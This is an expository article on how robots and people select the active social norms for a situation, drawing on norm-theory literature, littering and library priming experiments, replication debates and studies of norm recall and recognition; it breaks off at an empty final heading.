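# How Robots Select the Social Norms That Apply in a Given Situation

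## Norms, contexts and what it means for a norm to be active

Norm selection means picking, from all the social norms a person or robot knows, the few that matter where it is and for what it is about to do. People do this so easily that they rarely notice it. A robot that works in homes, shops or hospitals needs an explicit mechanism, and researchers in psychology and robotics have tried to build one modeled on how people do it. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) divides the ability into learning, representing, activating and applying norms, of which activation is the least familiar.

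A phone rings in a library. Its owner answers at once, whispers "hold on", walks out and takes the call outside in a normal voice. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, identify at least three norms in this situation. People should answer the phone when someone calls, they must not talk on the phone in a library, and in a library they may whisper briefly. All three apply when the phone rings, but the first two conflict, because answering normally would break the ban on talking and staying silent would leave the caller without an answer. The third norm lets the owner whisper "hold on", but none of the three tells the owner to walk out. Walking out resolves the conflict because the library norms stop applying outside, while the duty to answer still holds. The owner knows many other norms, such as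 how to queue and when to tip, but they are not active in this situation.

### What counts as a norm

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that one another follow it. They call these conditions prevalence and normative demand. The definition leaves out punishment because a community might maintain a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

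The demand condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do the same, but they do require each other to queue for coffee. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms because they cover a wide range of actions across many contexts, whereas a norm ties a particular action to a particular context.

In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri (2016) distinguishes habits from social norms by first asking whether people would carry on if others stopped. People would still use umbrellas in the rain, so umbrella use is a custom, a habit that many people happen to share. Wearing high heels does depend on others, since the wearer copies a fashionable crowd and would stop if the crowd did, but nobody reprimands a woman in flat shoes. Bicchieri speaks of a social norm only where people conform on condition that they believe most of the people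 who matter to them conform and most of those people think one ought to.

Following a norm can look the same as merely doing something common, which makes it difficult for a robot to learn norms by watching. Malle and colleagues point out that on a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because people who respect them usually do nothing that a camera could record.

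Prevalence is the more contestable half of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer would have seen very little sharing, yet only a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. The same entry reports a rival definition from Brennan and colleagues, under which a norm exists if a significant proportion of a group hold the matching attitude and a significant proportion know this, whether or not anyone follows the norm. In an ordinary library the two definitions will nearly always agree. They disagree about cases such as a rule that everyone endorses but hardly anyone follows, where a robot's designers have to choose which definition to use.

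### Norm types and notation

A norm can prescribe an action, prohibit it or permit it, and this is its norm type. Sarathy and colleagues write norms in a form that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⟹ D(A)

The Cs are context conditions, and the commas between them read "and". The arrow reads "then". A is an action or a state, and D holds the place of one of three letters: O for obligatory, F for forbidden, P for permitted. The whole line therefore reads "if all the conditions C hold, then A is obligatory", or forbidden, or permitted. One of their examples, in(library, X) ⟹ O state(X, quiet), reads "if X is in the library, then X must be quiet". The norms of the phone scene look like this in the same style:

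| Notation | Read aloud | Outside the door |
|---|---|---|
| rings(phone, X) ⟹ O answer(X) | If X's phone rings, X must answer it | Still applies |
| in(library, X) ⟹ F phone_talk(X) | If X is in the library, X must not talk on the phone | No longer applies |
| in(library, X) ⟹ P brief_whisper(X) | If X is in the library, X may whisper briefly | No longer applies, and X no longer needs it |

Logicians can define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on learning agents that follow norms, gives the usual equivalences. Forbidding p means making not-p obligatory, written F p ↔ O ¬p, where ¬ reads "not" and ↔ reads "exactly when". Permitting p means that not-p is not obligatory, written P p ↔ ¬O ¬p. It is still useful to keep the types separate in a robot's planner, because each affects planning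 differently. In the scheme of Malle and colleagues, prescriptions generate goals, permissions confirm goals that the robot already has, and prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when some step or consequence is prohibited. They also place norms on a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed, which leaves room for the many things that people merely suggest or frown upon.

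Permissions do not fit the definition of a norm well, since nobody demands that a library visitor whisper. They make more sense as limits on other norms. Alcaraz calls a norm "defeated" when a permission creates an exception to it and the condition of that exception holds. If a whisper counts as talking, then the permission to whisper defeats the ban for those two words, and the owner of the phone neither complies with the ban nor violates it. Alcaraz also describes a stricter reading, in which the ban still applies and the whisper is a violation, though perhaps the least bad one available.

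If the arrow is read as ordinary implication, the statement "if X is in the library, then X must yell" is true whenever X is out on the street, because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. Malle and colleagues note that plain implication has unattractive properties for reasoning about duties, and they offer D(A, C) instead, which ties the action directly to the context. Alcaraz uses a similar notation, O(p | q), which means "p is obligatory, given q".

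### Contexts and cues

Everything to the left of the arrow belongs to the context: the place, the time, the activity, the people present and their roles, including the robot's own role, such as assistant or guest. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a review, found that only 4 of the 58 papers it examined explicitly defined "social context". One of those definitions, by Nigam and Riek, counts the social norms for a robot in an environment as part of the robot's social context. This definition is natural but doesn't help with selection, because a robot that must already know the norms to know its context cannot use the context to find them.

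A robot has to infer the context from cues, which are perceivable features, such as bookshelves or a ringing phone, that count as evidence for a context or a norm. Cues can mislead. For example, bookshelves may suggest a library, but bookshops have them too, and few people there mind a phone call.

### Known, applicable, active, obeyed

Talk of a person "having" a norm runs together four things that can come apart.

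Knowing a norm means having it stored. For Malle and colleagues, the agent must also know that people in the community follow the instruction and demand it of each other. A loudspeaker that turns itself down at ten in the evening does not meet this requirement. An agent can also know a norm that does not apply to its current situation. A jogger in a park, for example, may know that people should not make phone calls in libraries.

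A norm is applicable when it holds in the current situation, whether or not the agent has noticed. It is active when the agent has retrieved it and is using it to make decisions. The norms active in an agent at a given moment form its active set. Suppose someone absorbed in a novel at a library answers the phone with a loud hello, then blushes a second later. The blush shows that the reader already knew the norm of speaking quietly there. The norm applied when the phone rang but became active only after the reader had spoken.

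The same gap appears in robots, and *NormAct* (2026) provides a way to measure it. This benchmark gives a robot's planner a first-person view of a scene and an ordinary goal, while an unstated norm also applies, such as turning off a faucet or staying out of a private room. The planner gets no hint in one condition, the norm's broad category in another, and the rule itself in a third. It has to retrieve the norm unaided when it gets no hint, but only has to follow it when given the rule. Current models seem to have little trouble following a stated norm once they can do the task at all. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reversed the household norms supplied to models controlling a simulated robot, so that, for instance, children were to be served before elders. Of the 57 runs that had passed under the original norms, 56 passed again.

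People may disobey an active norm, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for much worse ones. A surgeon on call sees the sign in the library and thinks of the people reading, but talks anyway because a patient is bleeding. The norm of silence was in the active set, but a weightier norm overrode it.

An onlooker often cannot tell these cases apart. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a newcomer to a library who sees someone eating in an armchair, although a sign forbids food and drink. The eater may have forgotten the rule, or remembered it and not cared. The difference affects how much blame a person deserves and what an engineer should repair in a robot. A robot that never retrieved the norm needs better retrieval, while one that retrieved it and overrode it may need different priorities. An engineer could tell which happened from a log of the active set, but not from a video of the robot's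 behaviour.

The four do not form a strict sequence, either. Someone who leaves the library and keeps whispering in the street has an active norm that no longer applies. A robot with a flat battery is silent in the library, but no norm is active in it. Malle and colleagues would not call this compliance, since they require the agent to try to follow the instruction because others follow it and demand it.

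The literature does not use these words consistently. Alcaraz calls a norm "activated" as soon as its condition follows from the agent's knowledge base, which is the same as being applicable if the knowledge base matches the world. Sarathy and colleagues use the word both for what happens in the mind of the phone's owner and for what follows formally from being in a library. The two senses coincide in a program that checks every norm against a complete and correct description of the scene, so the ambiguity is harmless there, but they can differ for a robot with a partial view and limited time.

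Psychology also has a "norm activation model", which goes back to Schwartz's *Normative influences on altruism* (1977). In this model, a norm is a person's own feeling of moral obligation to help. According to *The model of norm-regulated responsibility for proenvironmental behavior*, such a norm becomes active when someone sees that others are in need, knows of an action that would help, recognises that they can take it and feels personally responsible.

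### The selection problem

People probably know a very large number of norms, though nobody has a good count. In *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), a news item from the US defence research agency DARPA, programme manager Reza Ghanadan says there are "an enormous number" of norms and that a situation activates only a relevant subset. A robot could in principle compare every action it considers with every norm it holds, but Malle and colleagues expect this to lead quickly to a computational explosion. The robot would also have to check whether each norm's condition holds before applying it, which may mean looking around the room, working out who is in charge or remembering what somebody said ten minutes ago.

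Many norms apply in a library at any moment, including bans on setting fire to the shelves and on undressing in the reading room, but almost all of them are irrelevant while a phone is ringing. The owner of the phone needed three norms before the second ring. A robot therefore has to do more than find all the applicable norms. It must use incoming cues to select, from the many norms it has stored, a small active set that bears on its next action.

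## How surroundings bring norms to mind in people

Being in a library seems to have been enough to bring its norms to mind for the owner of the ringing phone, without anyone's reminder. Designers who attach a robot's norms to contexts assume that human memory works roughly this way. The direct evidence comes mainly from two sets of experiments, one on littering and one on keeping quiet. In both, changing what people saw changed how they behaved, but it is harder to tell whether a norm had become active in their minds.

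### Litter on the floor

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Only injunctive norms resemble norms as Malle and colleagues define them, since nobody demands an action merely because it is common. Cialdini and colleagues proposed that people follow whichever kind of norm they are paying attention to, and tested this in five field experiments.

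The first experiment took place in a hospital car park, with 139 visitors returning to their cars. The researchers either covered the floor with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups or cleaned it completely. As each visitor came out of the lift, an accomplice walked towards them and either dropped a large handbill in plain view or passed by. The visitors then found an identical handbill under their windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby, and a hidden observer noted whether they threw it on the ground.

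On the dirty floor, 41% of people littered, compared with 11% on the clean one, and the accomplice's littering widened this gap. On the dirty floor, 54% littered after seeing the accomplice drop a handbill and 32% without seeing it. On the clean floor, 6% littered after seeing it and 14% without seeing it. If people had imitated the accomplice, or thought the clean floor was already spoiled, more of them would have littered after seeing the handbill fall. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the falling handbill drew people's attention to the floor, which showed how most people behave there. The accomplice's littering had a significantly different effect on the two floors, but the drop from 14% to 6% on the clean floor, taken by itself, could have been due to chance.

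They looked for that drop again in two more experiments. At an amusement park, 358 visitors received a handbill just before turning onto a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already lay. On the clean path, 18% littered, compared with 10% of those who saw one handbill and about 40% of those who saw eight or more. The difference between 18% and 10% was again not statistically significant. The researchers then ran an experiment with 484 residents at the mailboxes of a women's dormitory, using a more striking piece of litter, a hollowed-out watermelon rind. This time 10.7% littered when the floor was clean and 3.6% when the rind lay there alone, a significant drop. When the rind lay among a lot of other litter, 26.7% littered.

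The fourth experiment was prompted by a chance observation. On a windy day, litter in the car park had blown into a neat line against a wall, as if swept there, and almost nobody added to it, even after watching the accomplice litter. So the researchers swept the litter into piles and observed another 127 visitors. When the litter was scattered, littering rose from 33% to 45% if the accomplice dropped a handbill. When the same litter was in piles, it fell from 29% to 18%. As before, the two changes differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant on its own.

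In one experiment, 259 drivers leaving a public library found handbills carrying one of five messages. Students had rated beforehand how closely the norm in each message was related to the norm against littering. Of the drivers asked not to litter, 10% dropped the handbill on the ground. The share rose to 15% for a request to recycle, 18% for one to turn off lights, 22% for one to vote, and 25% for a suggestion to visit an art museum, which involved no norm. The trend was significant, but the only two messages that differed significantly from each other were those about littering and the museum. This pattern fits the theory of spreading activation, in which thinking of one norm partly activates related norms in memory.

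In all five experiments the researchers measured only whether people dropped a piece of paper on the ground and, at the amusement park, how soon. Cialdini and colleagues concede that they could not check what people were attending to, and that a lone piece of litter may have reminded people of society's disapproval rather than of what most people do. The first three experiments can be explained without any norm in the sense used here, because a clean floor might just suggest that tidiness is sensible in that place. The fourth and fifth give better evidence that norms affected behaviour, because people responded to signs of what others approve of, and in the fourth the amount of litter stayed the same. But visitors in the fourth may have disliked the person who littered next to freshly swept piles and wanted to act differently from that person. The handbill messages in the fifth avoided this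 problem because no litterer appeared.

Later experiments strengthened the case for injunctive norms in particular. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000), a follow-up with the same main title, reported tests on 552 adults. The researchers used three procedures, one of them physiological arousal, to turn people's attention to norms. People conformed to the norm against littering only when their attention was on norms. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren had already reported in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (1993) that focusing people on disapproval reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, even when they could litter somewhere other than where the researchers had evoked the norm. Focusing them on what others do had a much narrower effect. A norm that comes to mind in one place can apparently keep guiding people in the next, which is useful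 for preventing litter but less so where the next place has different norms.

In field experiments described in The Psychologist, city dwellers sometimes confronted a litterer or cleaned up after one, but they seldom did so where the surroundings had already deteriorated. These responses are better evidence that surroundings bring norms to mind than people's own littering is, because confronting a stranger involves making a demand, which simple copying cannot easily explain.

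Replication results are mixed. The entry *A focus theory of normative conduct* in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies summarises a 2021 attempt by Bergquist and colleagues. People again littered less in clean surroundings than in littered ones, but the effect of a single piece of litter ran contrary to the original finding. Dear-Ferguson's (2025) dissertation on littering also describes the research on a single piece as contradictory. A larger-scale experiment supports the general effect of dirty surroundings. In *The power of a bad example*, Dur and Vollaard (2015) drastically reduced street cleaning for three months in a randomly chosen part of a residential area. Some residents began to clean up after themselves, but increased littering outweighed this, and both responses continued for a while after the experiment ended.

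The finding that people litter more in dirty places therefore seems fairly secure. The watermelon effect, in which people litter less after seeing a conspicuous violation, does not seem as secure. This weakens Cialdini and colleagues' case against plain imitation, because the effect was their best evidence.

### The picture of a library

Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003), in *The Silence of the Library*, tried to measure the norm in people's minds as well as in their behaviour. They first surveyed 66 students about libraries. Students who believed more strongly that people important to them expected quiet also reported being quieter. After controlling for this belief, the students' own attitudes and number of visits predicted nothing further. Being quiet in a library was evidently a norm for these students, at least by their own report.

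In the first experiment, 50 students looked at a photograph for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards, a second saw the library but only had to study the picture, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to go there. The students then had to decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Four of the words were the Dutch for "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper". People recognise a word faster when a related idea is already active in memory, so the reaction times indirectly measured how active the idea of silence was.

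In the second experiment, 69 students did the same picture task and then read ten words aloud into a headset microphone, supposedly to help design communication systems. The averages from both experiments were as follows.

| Picture and expectation | Time to recognise silence words | Time to recognise other words | Loudness of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, visit expected | 524 ms | 553 ms | 83.2 dB |
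| Library, no visit expected | 568 ms | 566 ms | 84.6 dB |
| Railway platform, visit expected | 578 ms | 562 ms | 84.5 dB |

The library picture alone had no detectable effect. Students who expected to go to the library recognised the silence words about 50 milliseconds faster than the others and spoke a little over one decibel more softly. For comparison, the men spoke about three decibels louder than the women. Differences in mood or arousal did not account for the softer voices. Aarts and Dijksterhuis reason that someone who passes a library on the way to the cafeteria has no use for its norms. If they are right, a robot should retrieve norms for the places where it is about to act, not for every place its camera recognises.

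The third experiment concerned manners in an expensive restaurant. Aarts and Dijksterhuis first timed how fast students agreed that words such as "tidy" described how one should behave there. A month later, 42 of these students looked at a picture of either the restaurant or the railway platform, expecting to visit the place shown, and then ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. Students who had seen the restaurant brushed away crumbs 1.79 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for those who had seen the platform. In the restaurant group, students who had answered faster a month earlier also brushed away crumbs more often, with a strong correlation of −0.65 between response time and brushing. There was no such link in the platform group.

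The word task comes closest to showing activation, but it measured the idea of silence, which a student could have in mind without thinking that anyone demands it. In the second experiment the students spoke more softly, but the researchers didn't measure what had come to mind. The restaurant experiment links activation to action better, since its timed task was about how one *should* behave, although that task took place a month before people ate the biscuit. None of the three experiments showed a norm becoming active and guiding an action in the same person at the same moment. In a follow-up, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003) found that the library effects depended on how inclined a person was to conform. This is easier to explain if the library brought a norm to mind than if it only triggered an association between words.

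### Doubts about priming

Each picture condition in the first experiment had about 17 students, and the main results of the first two experiments only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. These weaknesses matter more because many similar experiments have not held up well.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, distinguish semantic priming from social priming. In semantic priming, a person who has just read "nurse" recognises "doctor" more quickly. Social priming is the much bolder idea that incidental cues also change how people act. For example, a well-known study co-written by Dijksterhuis reported that people did 13 percent better in a trivia test after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Mac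 Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. Twelve produced a significant effect in the original direction, all by teams that included at least one of the original researchers. The average effect in the 52 replications by independent teams was practically zero.

Defenders reply that such effects are subtle and depend on details of the setting that a new laboratory may miss. Mac Giolla and colleagues find it hard to believe that all 52 independent attempts missed those details. A large meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues (2023) concluded that priming is real even after statistical corrections for biased publication. Mac Giolla and colleagues argue that no such correction is perfect, and that if the original studies are badly biased, any average of them is too. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the best-known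 case, Bargh's report that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The studies published by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly reversed effect to a very large one, and large preregistered studies have since failed to find the effect.

The word task in the library experiments uses semantic priming, which is more reliable than social priming, but its central finding, that the picture works only when people expect a visit, comes from only 50 students. The findings about softer voices and cleared crumbs are social priming and deserve real scepticism. The doubt is about whether a photograph and an instruction are enough to produce these effects, not whether people lower their voices in actual libraries, where there are signs, other readers and perhaps a librarian looking up.

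This criticism applies less to most of the littering experiments, because the floor was part of the place where people were deciding what to do, and they could learn something about that place from it. The exception is the experiment with the five handbills, in which a reminder to vote or to turn off the lights could reduce littering only through associations in memory. That result calls for the same caution as the result about crumbs.

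### Attention, scripts and expectations

Psychologists who agree that surroundings affect behaviour disagree about what the surroundings activate. According to Cialdini and colleagues' focus theory, people hold many norms, but a norm guides their actions only while they are paying attention to it. A builder who accepted this theory would let the robot's planner use only a small active set of norms, with cues determining which stored norms enter it, and would put most of the work into choosing those cues. The robot would also need separate records of what people do and what they approve of. With a single record, a robot in a messy office kitchen might take the dirty cups as evidence that people approve of leaving cups in the sink.

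Focus theory would be weakened if people followed a norm just as reliably while their attention was demonstrably elsewhere. There is a hint of this in the first car park experiment, where visitors littered significantly less on the clean floor than on the dirty one even when the accomplice merely walked past. Cialdini and colleagues had expected such a difference, because they assume that people are at least marginally aware of the norms around them. That is plausible, but if marginal awareness counts as focus, the theory becomes very hard to refute. A fair test would have to measure attention separately from behaviour, which the field experiments could not do.

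Aarts and Dijksterhuis suggest that strong associations, such as that between libraries and silence, may work without any awareness of the norm, while weaker ones need a conscious reminder. They say they have not tested this. Tidiness in public places may be weakly associated for many people, which would explain why a watermelon rind helped bring the norm to mind. A robot designed on this principle would apply some norms automatically and others only after an explicit cue.

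According to Bicchieri, who ties social norms to what people expect of each other, a person first classifies a situation as a familiar kind. This calls up a script, a stored outline of who does what and in which order. A restaurant script, for instance, includes guests and waiters, and ordering comes before eating and paying. The script also brings expectations about how others will behave and what they think one ought to do. Someone who takes a meal for a business dinner will have different expectations about who pays than someone who takes it for a family dinner, even if the table and food are the same.

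On this account, a robot most needs a good classifier of situations, and then a library of scripts with roles and stages. It would use context-first selection, but because people conform on condition that others conform and expect them to, it would also have to keep checking whether those conditions hold and relax a norm when they don't. Evidence that single cues bring norms to mind before people know what kind of situation they are in would count against the claim that people rely on scripts. Evidence that people keep conforming after learning that nobody else does, or cares, would count against the claim that conformity depends on expectations, at least for the norms Bicchieri calls social.

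The littering experiments support the explanation based on expectations more clearly than the one based on scripts. Visitors presumably put the car park in the same category of situation whether the litter was scattered or in piles, but the piles changed the evidence about what other people wanted. The library experiments, if one trusts them, fit the script explanation better, because a student who expects to visit the library has a role to play there, whereas one who only looks at a photograph does not.

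### Stored rules or completed patterns

Neither theory settles how the mind holds a norm. Robot designers usually write norms as rules, and some psychologists assume that evolution similarly equipped the mind to store norms as rules. In an influential model by Sripada and Stich (2006), people are born with one mechanism that picks up the norms of their community and another that stores them in "a data base of normative rules", detects violations and motivates people to comply and punish. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) disputes both the claim that these mechanisms are inborn and the emphasis on rules. The clearest examples of rules are sentences that people write or speak. Defining norms as rules in the head assumes what form they take there, which is what the research is supposed to investigate.

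Heyes starts instead from the behaviour of complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. She attributes this behaviour to two sets of processes. The implicit processes are genetically inherited and not specialised for norms, and they serve many functions in many species. The explicit processes are specific to norms, but children acquire them through social interaction, building them from the ability to reason and to think about other minds. In the library, this might mean that a visitor has learned to whisper from years of approving and disapproving looks, much as people learn habits from any other consequence, while explicit thinking lets the same visitor explain the rule to a child or argue that it is silly.

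A builder who followed Heyes would have the robot learn from approval and correction with the same methods it uses for everything else, rather than build it around a special norm module. The robot would also have a second system for understanding, stating and discussing rules in language. People would have to keep teaching it, as they teach children. Heyes would be wrong if researchers found a learning process that worked only for norms, or full-blown normative reasoning in children who had little chance to learn it from others.

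Defenders of inborn mechanisms cite how early such behaviour appears. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. But adults have already been correcting a three-year-old for three years, so early appearance alone does not settle whether the mechanisms are inborn. In the library experiments, students who had visited libraries or expensive restaurants more often did not show stronger effects. This suggests that much of the learning happens second-hand, but the evidence is weak because there were so few participants.

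Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, rely even less on rules than Heyes does. They model a person as if the brain contained a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In this model, the brain samples a likely continuation of what has happened so far, which they call predictive pattern completion. When someone walks into a library, the room, the time and the person's idea of who they are together make whispering the likely next step, without the person having to look up a rule for libraries.

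Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on when someone is standing too close, but they cannot state the norm precisely in a form that everybody shares. A robot with a store of written norms would have trouble with implicit norms like this one.

A robot that worked this way would have no store of norms to search. Its builder would give a model trained on human behaviour a description of the scene and a role, and let it continue from there. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put a stray mobile phone aside. A language model already has the knowledge to make such distinctions, which engineers once expected to have to spell out, so they can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would. Its typical failure,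 they suggest, is to lose track of its assigned role. The design also has a practical drawback that Leibo and colleagues do not dwell on. Without separate norms, there is no set of active norms to log, so an engineer would find it harder to tell whether the robot missed a norm or overrode it.

It is hard to say what would refute pattern completion as a theory of people. It might count against the theory if people retrieved norms as separate items, so that unlearning one left related norms unchanged, or if they took longer to decide the more norms they had stored for a place. It might also count against it if people could apply a newly learned rule at once in scenes unlike any they had met, although a defender could answer that the rule is now part of the context to be completed. Leibo and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean to describe how humans "really are" and that a theory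 can only be judged by its usefulness. That may satisfy someone building a robot, but probably not a psychologist who wants to know what happens in people's heads.

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, question whether these theories need to compete. They begin with normative regularities, which are patterns of conformity that social pressure maintains to some degree, and leave open what produces them. Most theorists assume that a single capacity underlies all such patterns, but they disagree about whether it consists of representing rules, holding certain beliefs and preferences, feeling a particular emotion or sharing goals with others. Because of this disagreement, researchers have argued for years over whether chimpanzees have norms and cannot settle the question, since evidence that would satisfy one definition is irrelevant to another. Westra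 and Andrews think that several mechanisms are most likely at work, in a mix that differs from norm to norm and from person to person.

Researchers in moral psychology spent years looking for the process behind moral judgement and found several processes with little in common. The same could well be true of norms. One person keeps quiet in the library out of habit, another because of the sign and a third for fear of the librarian, but their behaviour looks the same to an observer.

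A robot built on this pluralist view would use different mechanisms for different norms. It might adjust its speaking volume by a learned reflex, add posted bans to a list of explicit rules, and use a model trained on human examples to set conversational distance. Its builder would have to test each kind of norm separately, since success with one would be weak evidence about the others. The strongest evidence against Westra and Andrews would be a finding that distracting people disrupts every norm to the same extent in everybody, because a single mechanism would then be the simpler explanation. The restaurant experiment did find differences between people, but only in the strength of one association, which a single mechanism could explain equally well. Pluralism in this general form is compatible with almost any result, so it can't be properly tested until someone specifies which mechanism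 serves which norm.

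## Measuring which norms people link to which scenes

To test any of these accounts, researchers first need to know which norms a place brings to mind. Aarts and Dijksterhuis chose one norm, silence, and looked for its effects. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, asked about norms openly. They showed people pictures of everyday scenes. Some participants listed the norms that came to mind, and others judged actions one at a time. Memory researchers would call the first task recall and the second recognition. Participants knew what the questions were about, so the results do not depend on the unnoticed influences that have replicated poorly in social priming.

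Malle and colleagues mainly wanted to compare prescriptions with prohibitions, and there were reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Psychologists have often found that bad things affect people more strongly than good ones, which suggests that people should think of a scene's prohibitions first. But a prohibition has little use until someone considers breaking it. A visitor may need to know whether a particular beach permits nudity, because some do, but recalling the ban on murder at every visit would waste effort because no beach permits it.

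### Listing norms for a scene

The researchers started with 40 familiar settings and kept only the public ones, where people are most likely to share norms. From these, they chose eight that differed clearly from each other. One set of pictures showed a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom, and the other showed a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Each participant saw one set. Before each picture, a sentence assigned the participant a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this", because people in different roles, such as a waiter and a customer, have different duties in the same setting.

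Each participant then answered one question about each picture: what they were supposed to do there, what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do. They had 60 seconds per picture to type as many answers as they could. Two coders grouped answers that meant nearly the same thing. The results below come from 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. "Agreement" is the average share of participants who listed each of the ten most common norms for a scene. The last column gives the share of those norms that were in the top ten for only one scene.

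| Norm type | Norms listed per scene | Agreement | Found in one scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 6.37 | 37% | 87.5% |
| Permissions | 7.03 | 38% | 82.5% |
| Prohibitions | 4.95 | 27% | 48.8% |

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less, and repeated them across scenes far more often. Only five prescriptions appeared in the top ten for two scenes, and none appeared in the top ten for more than two. Widely shared norms tended to come to mind earlier, although the correlation was modest (−0.26).

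In Sarathy and colleagues' data on library permissions, 84% of participants listed reading and 68% listed studying. These came earliest, in about second place on average. Only 32% listed being quiet, and they did so late, in seventh or eighth place. The question probably explains this, since nobody needs permission to be quiet. The 2021 results also depend on the question. People may do whatever they must do, yet more than a third of the top-ten prescriptions were missing from the top-ten permissions for the same scene. A list therefore records what people think of in a minute when asked one question, which is much less than everything they would accept if asked about it.

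Each list came from only about 20 people, because the 119 participants were divided among three questions and two sets of pictures. A norm could enter the top ten even if only a handful of people mentioned it, so the uniqueness figures are only approximate. Malle and colleagues' 2019 paper on norm competence gave an earlier estimate of 95% uniqueness for prescriptions.

In a larger follow-up, Malle and colleagues recruited 120 people for each norm type and gave them 30 seconds per scene. They asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", in case the negation had slowed people down. Prohibitions were again lower on all three measures. The follow-up also asked people what they would want to do in each scene, or what came to mind. In the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations, so people who list norms are evidently not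 just naming whatever a picture reminds them of.

### Judging one action at a time

People may list few prohibitions because scenes do not bring them to mind, or only because they are hard to put into words. The recognition task required only yes-or-no answers. Participants saw a picture with a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" and answered it for 14 actions, one after another, before moving on to the next of four pictures. Each participant answered questions about only one norm type.

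Seven of the 14 actions were "local", meaning that people in the listing task had often named them for that scene and norm type. The other seven were "nonlocal", taken from the lists for other scenes. For example, people judging permissions for the library picture saw local actions such as reading and checking out a book, along with nonlocal actions such as eating (from the beach list), running (from the jogging path list) and washing hands (from the public restroom list).

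Malle and colleagues recruited 360 people and analysed the answers of 322, after excluding those who did not finish, gave too many answers at implausible speeds or said yes to hardly any local actions. In 2017, Sarathy and colleagues had described an experiment with 360 people that used the same questions and the same division into seven and seven. For permissions, they reported that people accepted 97.2% of local actions and 66.1% of nonlocal ones, and took about 1100 milliseconds to recognise a local action. Malle and colleagues' 2021 figures are 98%, 65% and 1095 milliseconds. Neither team says that the data are the same, but they almost certainly are, so the two papers report one recognition experiment, not a finding and its replication. The listing data probably overlap as well.

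In the next table, accepting an action means answering yes, so for prohibitions it means agreeing that the action is forbidden.

| Norm type | Local actions accepted | Nonlocal actions accepted | Time to accept local | Time to accept nonlocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

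People recognised local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than nonlocal ones. They recognised nonlocal prohibitions faster than local ones, but both kinds of prohibition took longer to recognise than any prescription or permission.

The researchers also calculated d′ (read "d prime"), which measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart regardless of how readily they say yes in general. The formula is

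d′ = z(local actions accepted) − z(nonlocal actions accepted)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For prohibitions, z(83%) is about 0.95 and z(68%) about 0.47, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. A value of zero would mean that people accepted local and nonlocal actions equally often. Across participants, the average was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. Under the usual assumptions, someone with a d′ of 1.44 who saw one local and one nonlocal action side by side would pick out the local one about 85% of the time. With a d′ of 0.50, that falls to about 64%.

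Malle and colleagues conclude that people think of what to do in a scene as soon as they see it, so they quickly recognise a prescription that applies there. They mostly don't think of prohibitions until they consider a particular action and check whether it is forbidden. The response times for "no" answers fit this account. People took 1443 milliseconds on average to deny that an action was prescribed, but 1779 to deny that it was forbidden and 1715 to deny that it was permitted. Denying that an action is permitted means saying that it is forbidden, so this answer may require the same slow check.

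### What a robot could copy

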